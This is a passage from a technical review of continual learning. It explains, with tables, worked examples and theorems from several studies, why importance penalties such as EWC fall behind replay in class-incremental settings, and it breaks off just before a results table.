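The table below shows a replay method's score minus EWC's score in the same study, in percentage points rounded to whole numbers. A negative value means EWC did better. A dash means the study does not report both scores for that condition.

| Benchmark | Study | Replay method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | van de Ven and Tolias | generative | 1 | 32 | 71 |
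| Permuted MNIST | van de Ven and Tolias | generative | −2 | 1 | 67 |
| Split MNIST | van de Ven and colleagues | 100 stored images per class | 0 | 31 | 68 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | van de Ven and colleagues | 100 stored images per class | 0 | 17 | 29 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Masana and colleagues | 2,000 stored images in all | – | – | 25 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | De Lange and colleagues | 4,500 stored images in all | −5 | – | – |
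| Split MNIST | de Haan and colleagues | DER++, 200 stored images in all | 1 | – | 51 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | de Haan and colleagues | DER++, 200 stored images in all | 0 | – | 41 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | de Haan and colleagues | DER++, 200 stored images in all | 5 | – | 6 |

Replay outperformed importance penalties in every study that measured the class-incremental gap, across different networks, datasets and kinds of replay. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The gap of 6 points on Tiny ImageNet is small because replay did badly there, and a larger replay buffer would presumably widen it. The domain-incremental column has few entries, ranging from 1 to 32 points.

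These comparisons show that penalties do worse than replay, but they are poorly suited to finding out why, because replacing a penalty with replay changes several things at once. The network trains on old and new classes together. The output units for old classes keep receiving positive examples. The training loss measures performance on old images at the current weights, whereas EWC relies on an approximation made at earlier weights. Replay also doesn't use EWC's diagonal approximation. Any one of these differences could account for EWC's low score.

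Moving from the task-incremental to the class-incremental condition has a similar problem. The network loses task identity at test time, but in most of these studies it also trains with a different output layer, in which old and new classes compete. The lost accuracy could come partly from this competition's effect on the weights during training and partly from having to choose among more classes at test time. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a network with the shared output layer and testing it twice, once with all the classes as possible answers and once with only the classes of the right task.

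A few results narrow the possible causes. In experiments by Masana and colleagues, freezing the output weights of old classes improved fine-tuning by only about two points, so drift in those weights is a small part of the problem. De Haan and colleagues used a frozen feature extractor, which rules out damage to the features as a necessary cause. In the 2022 comparison, A-GEM and ordinary replay had identical buffers, yet in the class-incremental condition A-GEM scored 24 points lower on split MNIST and 17 points lower on split CIFAR-100. Performance therefore depends a good deal on training the network to classify the old images alongside the new ones, and having them available is not enough.

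## Proofs and arguments about unknown task identity

Importance penalties fall furthest behind replay when the network must choose among the classes of all tasks. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) argue in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* that even a flawless penalty would have trouble in this setting. A penalty can preserve what the network has learned about telling the old classes apart, but the network has never learned to tell old classes from new ones, so the penalty has no such knowledge to preserve.

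### Old images never meet the new classes

The argument divides the network into two parts. The earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$. The last layer holds one weight vector $A_c$ for each class $c$, and the score for that class is the inner product $\phi(x)\cdot A_c$ (multiply matching entries and add up the results). The network answers with the highest-scoring class. After two tasks, it labels an image $x$ of an old class $i$ correctly only if both of these hold:

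$$\phi(x)\cdot A_i > \phi(x)\cdot A_j \quad \text{for every other old class } j$$

$$\phi(x)\cdot A_i > \phi(x)\cdot A_k \quad \text{for every new class } k$$

Training on the first task enforces the comparisons among old classes. Lesort and colleagues assume, generously, that the penalty keeps all of these true while the network learns the second task. But training never computes $\phi(x)\cdot A_k$ for an old image $x$ and a new class $k$, because the vector $A_k$ does not exist during the first task and the old image is unavailable during the second. No term in the loss therefore depends on whether the comparisons between old and new classes hold.

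Training on the second task moves both the features and the new vectors, so it can make such a comparison true or false, although the network gets no signal about the comparison. Lesort and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they add that learning cannot change a comparison that is not already true when the second task begins.

The reverse comparison, between a new image and the old classes, is possible during the second task because the new images are available and the old vectors already exist. If old and new classes share one softmax, training pushes each new image to score higher for its own class than for the old ones. The model should therefore misclassify many old images as new classes but few new images as old ones. De Haan and colleagues found this pattern when they tabulated the errors of online EWC. Nearly all the output probability had shifted to the most recent task,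 and accuracy on earlier tasks was close to zero.

The features, like the output layer, can be inadequate. Lesort's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning* (2020), gives the example of a network that first learns to tell white cats from black cats and then white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough to solve both tasks, so the network can do each perfectly without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs. Protecting its ability to recognize colour doesn't help it decide whether a white animal is a cat or a dog.

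A related problem arises when a feature that was useless in the old task becomes useful in the new one. If the second task were dogs against fish, fur would become good evidence for "dog", and the model could then mistake the first task's cats for dogs because they have fur too. When each task has only one class, there are no classes to compare within a task, and Lesort and colleagues point out that the penalty then has nothing meaningful to protect.

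### A worked example in two dimensions

Lesort and colleagues illustrate the output-layer problem with a toy classifier in which every input is a pair of numbers and training adjusts only the class vectors. The first task has two points, $[-1, 1]$ of class 0 and $[1, 1]$ of class 1. The vectors $A_0 = [-1, 0]$ and $A_1 = [1, 0]$ solve it because each point scores 1 for its own class and −1 for the other.

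The second task adds $[0, -2]$ of class 2 and $[-3, -2]$ of class 3. The classifier learns $A_2 = [1, 2]$ and $A_3 = [-1, 3]$, and leaves $A_0$ and $A_1$ exactly as they were, which is the most that any penalty could achieve. The point of class 2 scores −4 for class 2 and −6 for class 3, and the point of class 3 scores −7 for class 2 and −3 for class 3, so the classifier solves the second task too. Here are the scores when all four classes compete:

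| Point | True class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 1]$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| $[1, 1]$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| $[0, -2]$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | tie between 0 and 1 |
| $[-3, -2]$ | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | 0 |

Lesort and colleagues note that the old point $[-1, 1]$ still scores 1 for its own class but scores 4 for class 3. The classifier gets all four points wrong, though it solves both tasks perfectly when it is given the task each point comes from.

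The errors on the two new points come from training classes 2 and 3 only against each other, as separate heads would. With a shared softmax, the classifier could correct them, for example with $A_2 = [0, -2]$ and $A_3 = [-3, -1]$. The point of class 2 then scores 4 for its own class and at most 2 for any other, and the point of class 3 scores 11 for its own class and at most 4 for any other. But the classifier still assigns the old point $[-1, 1]$ to class 3, by a score of 2 to 1.

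The classifier would get all four points right if $A_3$ were $[-1, -1]$ instead and the other three vectors were unchanged. But the point of class 3 would then score only 5 for its own class, so the loss on the new task would be higher than with $[-3, -1]$. Training on the new data therefore favours $[-3, -1]$, which misclassifies the old point. A penalty on $A_0$ and $A_1$ does not affect this choice, because neither of them moves.

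### Experiments on digits, clothing and Japanese characters

Lesort and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST-Fellowship, a sequence of three ten-class datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). In one condition, the network had a single output layer for all 30 classes. In the other, it had a separate head for each dataset and received the task identity at test time.

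They trained for five passes over each dataset and compared five methods:

- fine-tuning;
- EWC;
- a variant of EWC that keeps some of the interactions between weights in the same layer;
- orthogonal gradient descent, which has no penalty term but removes from each training step the part that would disturb earlier tasks;
- replay with 100 stored images per class.

Orthogonal gradient descent and the two forms of EWC clearly beat fine-tuning when given task identity, but did little better than fine-tuning without it. The EWC variant did somewhat better than the others, but its advantage looked unstable and it was still far below replay, which did well in both conditions.

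The tuning weakens this result a little, because Lesort and colleagues chose the penalty strengths that worked best with task identity and reused them in the 30-class condition, where other strengths might have worked better. The penalties failed here too even though the datasets look very different, with shirts in one and digits in another. This suggests that the failure doesn't require visual similarity between old and new classes.

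They also recorded the features that each trained network computed for 200 test images and projected them onto a plane. Only the network trained with replay kept the three datasets clearly apart. Projections of this kind distort distances, so the plot is weak evidence, but it fits the claim that the problem lies in the features as well as the output layer. Poor features can't be the whole explanation, since the penalties also failed when de Haan and colleagues used frozen, pretrained features.

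### How new examples push old outputs down

The problem so far has been a lack of information about old images. Training with a shared softmax also pushes the model toward misclassifying them.

Suppose a network has learned the digits 0 and 1 and is now learning 2 and 3, with all four digits in one softmax. For an image of a 2, it assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "0", 0.2 to "1", 0.2 to "2" and 0.1 to "3". With the usual cross-entropy loss, the training step raises the score of the correct class in proportion to one minus its probability, here 0.8. It lowers every other score in proportion to that class's probability, here 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. No image in the new task is labeled 0 or 1, so training on it always lowers those two scores. The decreases become small only when both classes have probabilities near zero on the new images.

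The network can do this crudely, by lowering the scores of "0" and "1" by the same amount for every image. This doesn't affect the choice between 0 and 1, so accuracy on the old task doesn't change when task identity is given. Without task identity, the network may classify every old image as 2 or 3. Even an ideal penalty, based on the full Fisher matrix, would not prevent this if only the units for 0 and 1 took part in the softmax during the first task, because lowering both scores equally changes none of the probabilities in that task. The diagonal approximation does penalize it, but only because it treats the changes to the two scores as unrelated.

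Some experimenters, including van de Ven and colleagues in 2022, keep the units for all classes active from the start. The first task's loss then includes the score of "2" on old images, which removes one premise of Lesort and colleagues' argument. Keeping all units active hardly helped in practice, probably because the Fisher information is small for classes with low predicted probability. With respect to a class's raw score, the Fisher value is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. If the network gives "2" a probability of 0.001 on an old image, the value is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 at a probability of one half. Raising the score of "2" by 7 would lift its probability on that image to about 52% and add about 0.74 to the loss, but a quadratic approximation with this Fisher value gives an increase of only about 0.02.

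De Haan and colleagues made the downward push the centre of their own theory. They split the gradient of the loss for a new image $x_B$ with label $y$ into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_B) = \underbrace{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{new}} (p_c - \mathbf{1}_{c=y})\,\nabla_\theta z_c(x_B)}_{\text{learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{old}} p_c\,\nabla_\theta z_c(x_B)}_{\text{interference}}$$

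Here $z_c$ is the raw score of class $c$, $p_c$ is its probability, and $\mathbf{1}_{c=y}$ is one for the correct class and zero for the others. Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the interference part lowers the old classes' scores. The direction of the interference part varies between images because it depends on how each image activates the network.

A penalty that depends only on the weights adds the same vector to the gradient for every image. De Haan and colleagues prove that this vector cannot cancel the interference on every new image if the interference differs between any two of them. Their one-line proof is that a single vector cannot equal two different ones.

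The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish that penalties must fail. De Haan and colleagues themselves show that when regularized training converges, the penalty's gradient balances the average gradient on the new data. A penalty can therefore offset the interference on average. They argue, but don't prove, that the variation around the average still suppresses the old outputs.

The proof can't explain EWC's failure by itself, because its premises also hold for a penalty that succeeds. The exact average loss on the old data, with all classes competing, depends only on the weights, and its gradient at any given weights is a single vector that cannot cancel the interference image by image. Adding this loss to the new task's loss gives joint training, which works. In principle, a weight-only penalty can succeed if it represents the old loss well enough, but EWC's penalty does not.

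### Which task, and which class within it

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, divide class-incremental prediction into two problems. Assuming that no input belongs to two classes or two tasks, the probability of class $j$ in task $k$ is a product:

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid x, \text{task } k) \times P(\text{task } k \mid x)$$

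A task-incremental test measures the probability of the class given the task, and a class-incremental network must also estimate the probability of the task. The network's class probability is the product of these two, so taking the logarithm splits the classification loss into the sum of a within-task loss and a task-prediction loss. Kim and colleagues prove that if the two losses are at most $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the class-incremental loss is at most $\epsilon + \delta$. Conversely, if the class-incremental loss is at most $\eta$, each of the two losses is also at most $\eta$. Good performance on both problems is therefore necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental performance.

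This accounts for the 20% that penalties score on split MNIST. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, online EWC scored 99.2% with task identity and 20.2% without it. A network that is right 99% of the time within each task but assigns every image to the last of the five tasks would score 19.8%, so a network can keep near-perfect accuracy within the old tasks and still score no better than fine-tuning.

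But the two scores come from differently trained networks, so the 99% doesn't show how well the class-incremental network would do within each task. Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) tested this more closely in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, repeated each run ten times, and plotted accuracy within each task alongside accuracy over all classes seen so far. EWC largely prevented the decline in within-task accuracy seen with fine-tuning, but class-incremental accuracy fell just as far as it did with fine-tuning. They describe both curves as results for one model. If so, the network still held most of what it had learned about each old task and went wrong in choosing the task.

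Kim and colleagues also link task prediction to out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognizing that an input belongs to none of the classes a model knows. Suppose each task has a detector that gives the probability that an image belongs to that task. Dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs then predicts the task. They prove that good detectors yield good task prediction, and vice versa.

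They use this to explain the gap between penalties and replay. Training with a penalty protects important weights but never teaches the network to recognize images from outside a task. Replay does teach this, because the replayed images are examples of what doesn't belong to the current task. It does so only partly, since the network learned the early tasks without seeing anything from later ones. This explanation is an interpretation, because the theorems apply to a finished model regardless of how it was trained. They show what a penalty-trained network must be bad at, but don't prove that penalties cause the weakness.

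### The infeasibility and feasibility theorems

Khademi Nori and Kim object to calling all loss of accuracy "forgetting", because a network can't forget a distinction it never learned. They call a network's inability to separate classes from different tasks "task confusion" and try to prove that it makes optimal class-incremental learning impossible for a large family of methods.

Khademi Nori and Kim rewrite a classifier's loss as a sum over pairs of classes. Ten digits form 45 pairs. In Split MNIST, five of these are within a task, such as 2 and 3, and the other 40 cross tasks, such as 3 and 8. The paper defines a discriminative class-incremental learner (one that learns the probability of each class given the image) as a model that minimizes the within-task losses, one task after another. If it forgets nothing, it ends up minimizing the sum of those losses.

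The infeasibility theorem states that a model that minimizes the sum of within-task losses does not minimize the total loss if the two losses are "incompatible". Here, two functions are incompatible if they have different minimizers and each has a nonzero slope at the other's minimizer. The proof follows directly from this definition. The total loss has a nonzero slope at the weights that minimize the sum of within-task losses, so those weights can't minimize the total loss.

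The theorem's result depends almost entirely on this assumption. Khademi Nori and Kim defend it by arguing that different tasks have different data and that forgetting would not occur if the tasks' minimizers coincided. That is plausible, but the theorem does not quantify the shortfall from joint training, so a shortfall of 0.1 points is as consistent with it as one of 78 points. The definition of the learner also fits separate heads better than a shared softmax, which trains new images against old classes and so covers half of each cross-task comparison.

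The feasibility theorem concerns generative models, which learn what the images of each class look like. Their loss is a sum of one term per class, with no terms for pairs of classes. The total is therefore as low as it can be if the model learns each class as well as possible and later training doesn't damage what it has learned. This theorem too depends on preventing forgetting, which the generative classifiers in the experiments do by adding new parameters for each class.

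"Optimal" in this theorem refers to the generative loss, so an optimal model may still be less accurate than a jointly trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, Khademi Nori and Kim's generative classifier scored 56.0%, compared with 82.1% for an ordinary classifier trained jointly.

Khademi Nori and Kim also hypothesize that penalty methods can never exceed $100/T$ percent accuracy after $T$ tasks, which is 20% for five tasks and 10% for ten. The penalties in their experiments stay below this ceiling. They acknowledge that some results by Masana and colleagues exceed it, but don't explain the discrepancy. Permuted MNIST is a larger exception. In van de Ven and Tolias's ten-task comparison, the penalties and even fine-tuning exceeded the 10% ceiling. The ceiling applies to a network that assigns every image to the last task, which networks don't always do.

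### How much correcting the output layer recovers

If the downward push on old outputs were the only problem, removing it should let a penalty method recover most of the lost accuracy. Khademi Nori and Kim tested several methods that do something similar.

The "labels trick" masks the output units of old classes during training, so that new examples can't lower their scores. CWR+ trains a fresh set of output weights for each task, then centres them around zero before adding them to the stored ones, so that no task's scores start with an advantage. It freezes the rest of the network after the first task. AR1, a method by Maltoni and Lomonaco, treats the output layer as CWR+ does but keeps training the other layers with an SI penalty. Comparing AR1 with SI therefore indicates roughly how much the output layer limited SI's performance.

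The table shows average class-incremental accuracy over ten runs, in percent. CORe50 contains video frames of everyday objects. Each sequence has five tasks, except CIFAR-100, which has ten. The last two methods before joint training are generative and store no images; streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) keeps a mean for each class.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
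| Fine-tuning | 19.9 | 18.7 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| EWC | 19.9 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 18.7 |
| SI | 19.9 | 18.0 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| Labels trick | 33.0 | 19.2 | 23.4 | 41.6 |
| CWR+ | 39.0 | 22.7 | 9.3 | 40.8 |
| AR1 | 49.4 | 25.1 | 21.0 | 44.1 |
| SLDA | 87.3 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 70.8 |
| Generative classifier | 93.8 | 56.0 | 49.5 | 70.8 |
| Joint training | 98.2 | 82.1 | 54.1 | 71.9 |

AR1 closes 38% of the gap between SI and joint training on MNIST, 11% on CIFAR-10, 26% on CIFAR-100 and 48% on CORe50. Bias in the output layer therefore seems to account for between a tenth and a half of SI's shortfall in these experiments.

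The results also show some benefit from the penalty, even though SI alone is no better than fine-tuning on three of the four datasets. Once the output layer is corrected, letting the other layers learn under an SI penalty (AR1) beats freezing them (CWR+) by ten points on MNIST and almost twelve on CIFAR-100. But the labels trick, which has no penalty, beats AR1 on CIFAR-100, so the benefit isn't consistent. EWC with the old outputs masked would isolate the effect of the push more cleanly, but the comparison doesn't include it.

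Correcting outputs after training can help too. Kim and colleagues took a network trained with learning without forgetting on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. They rescaled its outputs with a temperature and slightly altered the test images to improve out-of-distribution detection. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%, although detection became slightly worse. They attribute the gain to the network being less biased towards recent tasks. The weights already contained information that was not reflected in the biased outputs. Learning without forgetting isn't an importance penalty, though, so the gain may not be the same size for importance-penalty methods.

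### Separating tasks without old images

Class means and generative classifiers are the clearest evidence that a learner can tell old classes from new ones without old images. SLDA computes each class's mean feature vector and estimates how features vary around the means, using one estimate for all classes. It then assigns a test image to the class whose mean fits best, given that variation. A generative classifier uses a full model of each class's images and chooses the class whose model fits the test image best.

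Neither method ever trains on a 3 and an 8 together. Both compare the classes at test time, which works because the scores have a common scale. A probability distribution over images must sum to one, so a model that assigns high probability to 8s has less left for 3s. An ordinary output unit has no such limit, so during the last task of split MNIST, the score for "8" can become high on every image that isn't a 9, including all the old digits.

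On CORe50, both methods came within about a point of joint training. On CIFAR-10 they fell well short of it, but even SLDA, the simpler of the two, scored about twice as high as EWC. So a learner can score higher than EWC and SI without old images. The two higher-scoring methods do need some way to keep their stored knowledge valid. A stored class mean, for example, becomes misleading if the feature extractor changes after the learner computes it.

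Kim and colleagues give a counterexample that is closer to the penalties. Hard attention to the task (HAT) learns a mask for each task that selects the units the task uses, then keeps later tasks from changing the weights that matter to those units. This resembles an extremely strong importance penalty, except that each task also gets its own mask and head. At test time, the network processes the image with each task's mask and picks the class with the highest output across all tasks.

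HAT trains each head without reference to the others, so it lacks every cross-task comparison that Lesort and colleagues describe. Without task identity or old images, it still scored 81.9% on MNIST split into five tasks and 62.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.9% and 96.7% when given task identity. On these figures, the missing comparisons lower HAT's MNIST accuracy by 18 points, while EWC loses almost 80 without task identity. The networks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but missing comparisons seem to explain only part of EWC's failure. A network with a shared softmax also pushes down its old outputs when it trains on new examples, which HAT avoids because those examples never train its old heads.

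Kim and colleagues then replaced HAT's ordinary training on each task with CSI, an out-of-distribution detection method that treats rotated copies of images as outliers. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on MNIST and 87.8% on CIFAR-10. Within-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only two points, from 96.7% to 98.7%, so most of the 25-point gain in overall accuracy must have come from better task prediction, as their theory implies.

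In the same experiments, DER++ with a buffer of 200 images scored 95.3% on MNIST and 66.0% on CIFAR-10. A method that stores no images therefore beat a strong replay method by almost 22 points on CIFAR-10. CSI uses much heavier data augmentation than DER++, which probably explains part of the difference.

Old images can still help with task prediction. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a standard out-of-distribution detector is the wrong tool because it must detect any unfamiliar input. In class-incremental learning, the other learned tasks are known and replay data from them may be available, so the learner can measure how much better an image fits one task than the others.

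Equilibrium Fisher control, proposed by de Haan and colleagues, is the most direct challenge to the idea that EWC fails because it has too little information. The method stores only what EWC stores. For each training image, it turns the penalty into a preservation signal to each unit, which is stronger when the image activates connections that mattered to old tasks and have since changed. A learning signal pushes the network's activity towards the right answer, while the preservation signal opposes some of the changes. The weights change only after the activity settles, in the direction that would reduce the learning signal needed next time.

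Without replay, this method scored 51.4% on split MNIST and 50.2% on split CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental condition, where EWC scored about 20% on both. It scored only 8.8% on Split Tiny ImageNet. DER++ did better on all three. The new method's scores also varied between random seeds, with standard deviations of about five points on split MNIST and seven on split CIFAR-10. Letting the activity settle for every training step takes a lot of computation, and de Haan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't scale well to larger networks.

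They credit the improvement to protection that varies with each image, as their theory about interference predicts. But the method changes the whole learning rule, so the scores don't isolate the effect of that protection. The scores do show that EWC's stored values can support far better class-incremental accuracy than EWC gets from them.

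## What a stored penalty and a replayed example tell the learner about old tasks

EWC and replay both estimate the loss on the old data at the network's current weights, which a continual learner can't compute once most of that data is gone. EWC uses a quadratic formula fixed at the end of the old task, while replay recomputes the loss on a small sample of old examples. EWC's error grows as the weights move away from the old solution, and replay's error depends mainly on how well the sample represents the old data.

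### A classifier with one weight

In a simple case, a classifier has a single weight $w$ and one old example, with input 1 and label "yes". It gives "yes" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$. Training on the old task stopped at $w = 4$, where $p$ is 0.982 and the loss is 0.018. The curvature of the loss, which equals the Fisher information, is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0177 at this weight.

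A new task now pulls the weight down to 0. With $\lambda$ set to 1, EWC adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0177 \times 4^2 = 0.14$ to the loss. But the classifier now gives "yes" a probability of only one half, so the true loss has risen by 0.675, almost five times as much. Other moves give other errors:

| New weight | True change in the old loss | EWC's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.018 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
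| 2 | 0.109 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.141 |
| −4 | 4.000 | 0.565 |

Changing $\lambda$ doesn't fix this, because the penalty is too weak for a move to 0 and too strong for a move to 8. Multiplying it by 4.8 makes it correct at 0, but it then adds about 0.675 to the loss for a move to 8, even though that move would make the classifier slightly better at the old task.

A replay learner that has stored the example computes $\ln(1+e^{-w})$ at the current weight, so it makes no error in this tiny case.

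Many images resemble this example once a network is well trained, because the network is confident about them and their loss is almost flat near the old weights. In the class-incremental condition, training on new classes can then make the network misclassify old images that it had confidently classified correctly, while the penalty barely changes.

### Three sources of the penalty's error

EWC assumes that the old loss has zero slope at the old weights. In the example, the slope at $w = 4$ is −0.018, because the loss keeps falling slightly as the weight grows and training stops before the slope reaches zero. Over a move of 4 units, the neglected slope accounts for 0.072 of the missing 0.534. The slope matters most for small moves. Going from 4 to 3.9 raises the true loss by about 0.0019, nearly all of it from the slope, but EWC's penalty is only 0.0001.

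The other 0.462 comes from the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, which a quadratic formula leaves out. These terms describe how the curvature changes as the parameters move.

The stored curvature also becomes outdated as the weights move away from where it was measured. The true curvature is 0.105 at $w = 2$, six times the stored value, and 0.25 at $w = 0$, fourteen times the stored value. Over the move from 2 to 0, the true loss rises by 0.566, but the original penalty adds only 0.106. If the learner could measure the slope and curvature again at $w = 2$, the new quadratic formula would predict a rise of 0.448. Measuring again would therefore avoid much of the error, but it requires old data, which an exemplar-free method doesn't have.

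De Haan and colleagues looked for the effect of stale curvature in a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, small enough that they could compute the full Fisher matrix. They trained it on two tasks from split MNIST and compared a penalty based on that matrix with their own equilibrium method. The old task's loss rose by similar amounts under both, but its accuracy fell less under the equilibrium method. They suspect that the fixed matrix had become misaligned with the true curvature as the weights moved. The evidence is indirect, because the two methods differ in much more than the age of their curvature estimates. The equilibrium method also stores a diagonal Fisher from the old weights, which they acknowledge goes stale too.

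### Rebuilding the old gradient

Since training follows the slope of the loss, a substitute for the old data has to get the gradient right. Khan (2024), in the talk *How to Build Machines That Adapt Quickly*, describes weight penalties, distillation and replay as different ways to reconstruct the gradient that the old data would have produced. For the logistic loss, the old gradient splits into two parts:

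$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_A(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_i \nabla_\theta z_i(\theta)\,\big[p_i(\theta) - p_i(\theta^*_A)\big]}_{\text{change in predictions}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \nabla_\theta z_i(\theta)\,\big[p_i(\theta^*_A) - y_i\big]}_{\text{old prediction errors}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for old example $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is the correct label, 0 or 1. Khan derives the same split for squared error.

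In the one-weight example, the true slope of the old task's loss at $w = 2$ is −0.119. Of this, −0.101 comes from the prediction falling from 0.982 to 0.881, and −0.018 comes from the gap between the old prediction and the label. The slope of EWC's penalty there is only −0.035, so the penalty resists the new task less than a third as strongly as the old task's loss would.

Distillation on stored examples gives the part of the old-task gradient that comes from changed predictions. It omits the part that comes from the old network's errors, which a learner can measure only with the correct labels. It can't calculate that part once and store it, because $\nabla_\theta z_i$ changes with the weights. Training on the stored labels as well supplies the missing part, which is a reason to combine the two, as DER++ does.

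*Knowledge-Adaptation Priors* (Khan and Swaroop, 2021) reports that combining terms for the weights and the predictions can often recover the fully retrained model to any desired accuracy, given enough stored examples. EWC has no comparable way to improve its approximation, because the size of the network fixes how much it stores.

Daxberger et al. (2023), in *Improving Continual Learning by Accurate Gradient Reconstructions of the past*, combined online EWC, distillation on stored examples, and ordinary replay of their labels. The stored examples reconstruct their own share of the old tasks' gradient, and the penalty can roughly estimate the share from examples not in memory.

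They tested it on ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 100 classes, with a ResNet-18 of about 11 million weights. The memory ranged from 200 to 10,000 images per task, and at the top of that range it held 7.5% of the data. Each ingredient helped at different memory sizes:

- Distillation alone did poorly with small memories. It improved as the memory grew to 3.8% of the data, then began to decline.
- Adding EWC to distillation raised accuracy when the memory was small but didn't help when it was large.
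- Adding the labels as well gave a substantial gain at the largest memory.

Daxberger et al. suggest that distillation declined because the errors it does not account for accumulate as more examples are stored. Across their benchmarks, the full hybrid reached over 80% of joint training's performance with less than 10% of the past data. Khan reports that the hybrid reached 78% accuracy on ImageNet with the 7.5% memory.

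The pattern fits the comparison of errors, because a rough summary of all the old data helps most when the sample of real examples is small. However, these benchmarks were all task-incremental, where penalties already do fairly well, so we can't infer from the result whether EWC would add anything in the class-incremental condition.

### What the perfect-memory theorem proves

A more abstract argument for replay asks what a learner must remember if it is never to forget. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, start from a pass-or-fail criterion, such as a loss below some threshold. Each task $i$ then has a set of acceptable weights, $\text{SAT}_i$. An optimal learner's weights must be acceptable for every task so far:

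$$\theta_t \in \text{SAT}_1 \cap \text{SAT}_2 \cap \dots \cap \text{SAT}_t$$

Suppose a model has one weight. Values from 0 to 10 solve the first task and values from 3 to 20 solve the second, so only values from 3 to 10 solve both. The learner settles on 5. Only 2 and 9 solve the third task. The right choice is 9, because it solves all three tasks, but a quadratic penalty centred on 5 favours 2 because it is closer. To choose correctly, the learner needs information about which other weights solve the first two tasks.

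Knoblauch and colleagues call this knowledge perfect memory. They group weights that no possible task could distinguish. The learner must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every group that still solves all the past tasks. This doesn't require keeping all the data; in the one-weight example, the numbers 3 and 10 are enough.

Their theorem states that an optimal learner has perfect memory under three conditions. Every solution it can reconstruct must solve the past tasks, its set of solutions must only shrink as tasks arrive, and for any group of equivalent weights, some sequence of possible tasks must leave that group as the only solution. The result depends mainly on the last condition, because if a future task might rule out every solution but one, a learner that has lost track of that one will fail.

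The setting is demanding because the learner must handle any sequence of the permitted tasks and can't assume that later tasks resemble earlier ones. Taken literally, the definition of "optimal" requires the learner to satisfy every task in every sequence, but some of the task collections that Knoblauch and colleagues use include tasks that share no solution. The argument makes sense if "optimal" means finding a common solution whenever one exists.

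They also conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They illustrate this with a linear model that must predict each data point to within a fixed error. But a learner that kept all the data points could use linear programming to find a common solution quickly. The hardness therefore seems to depend on how the learner represents the acceptable weights.

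Knoblauch and colleagues argue that stored examples approximate the old tasks, so the weights that fit the examples approximate the weights that solve those tasks. A penalty instead assumes a particular shape for the region where old and new solutions overlap, and they think this assumption usually fails badly. The argument is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem is about optimal learners, so it can't rank two imperfect ones, and a buffer of 200 images doesn't give a learner perfect memory either. How good the approximation is at a given buffer size has to be measured by experiment.

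Knoblauch and colleagues also note that their results hold for models that receive the task identity. A learner would need perfect memory with or without it, so the theorem can't explain why penalty methods depend so much on being given the task identity.

### The errors that replay makes

If a learner picks $M$ old examples at random, their average loss at any fixed weights is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the old data. Its typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss across examples. If $\sigma$ is 1, the error is about 0.1 with 100 stored examples and 0.01 with 10,000. *An Effective Dynamic Gradient Calibration Method for Continual Learning* (2024) treats the gradient noise from this sampling as the main weakness of a small store. It adapts techniques from ordinary training that bring noisy gradient estimates closer to the gradient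 over the full dataset.

The estimate becomes biased once the network trains on the buffer. On van de Ven and Tolias's training schedule for split MNIST, a network with 100 stored images per digit would train on each of the 800 stored images from earlier tasks about 320 times during the last task, and on each new image about 20 times. It can fit the stored images closely while its loss on the rest of the old data rises.

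In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) found that replay tends to keep the network in the low-loss region it had reached at the end of the old task. But the loss there is low for the stored examples, and overfitting to them can hurt accuracy on other old images. They report evidence of this overfitting on three benchmarks. Many class-incremental benchmarks allow only 20 stored examples per class, according to *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* (2025).

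Generated examples avoid the small sample but introduce the generator's mistakes. Krawczyk and Gepperth (2024), in *An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning*, compared 50 stored examples per class with three kinds of generator. One was a variational autoencoder. The other two were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to fool a second network that tries to spot fakes. For CIFAR-10 they replayed features from a frozen, pretrained network instead of whole images. These are the class-incremental accuracies, in percent, averaged over five runs:

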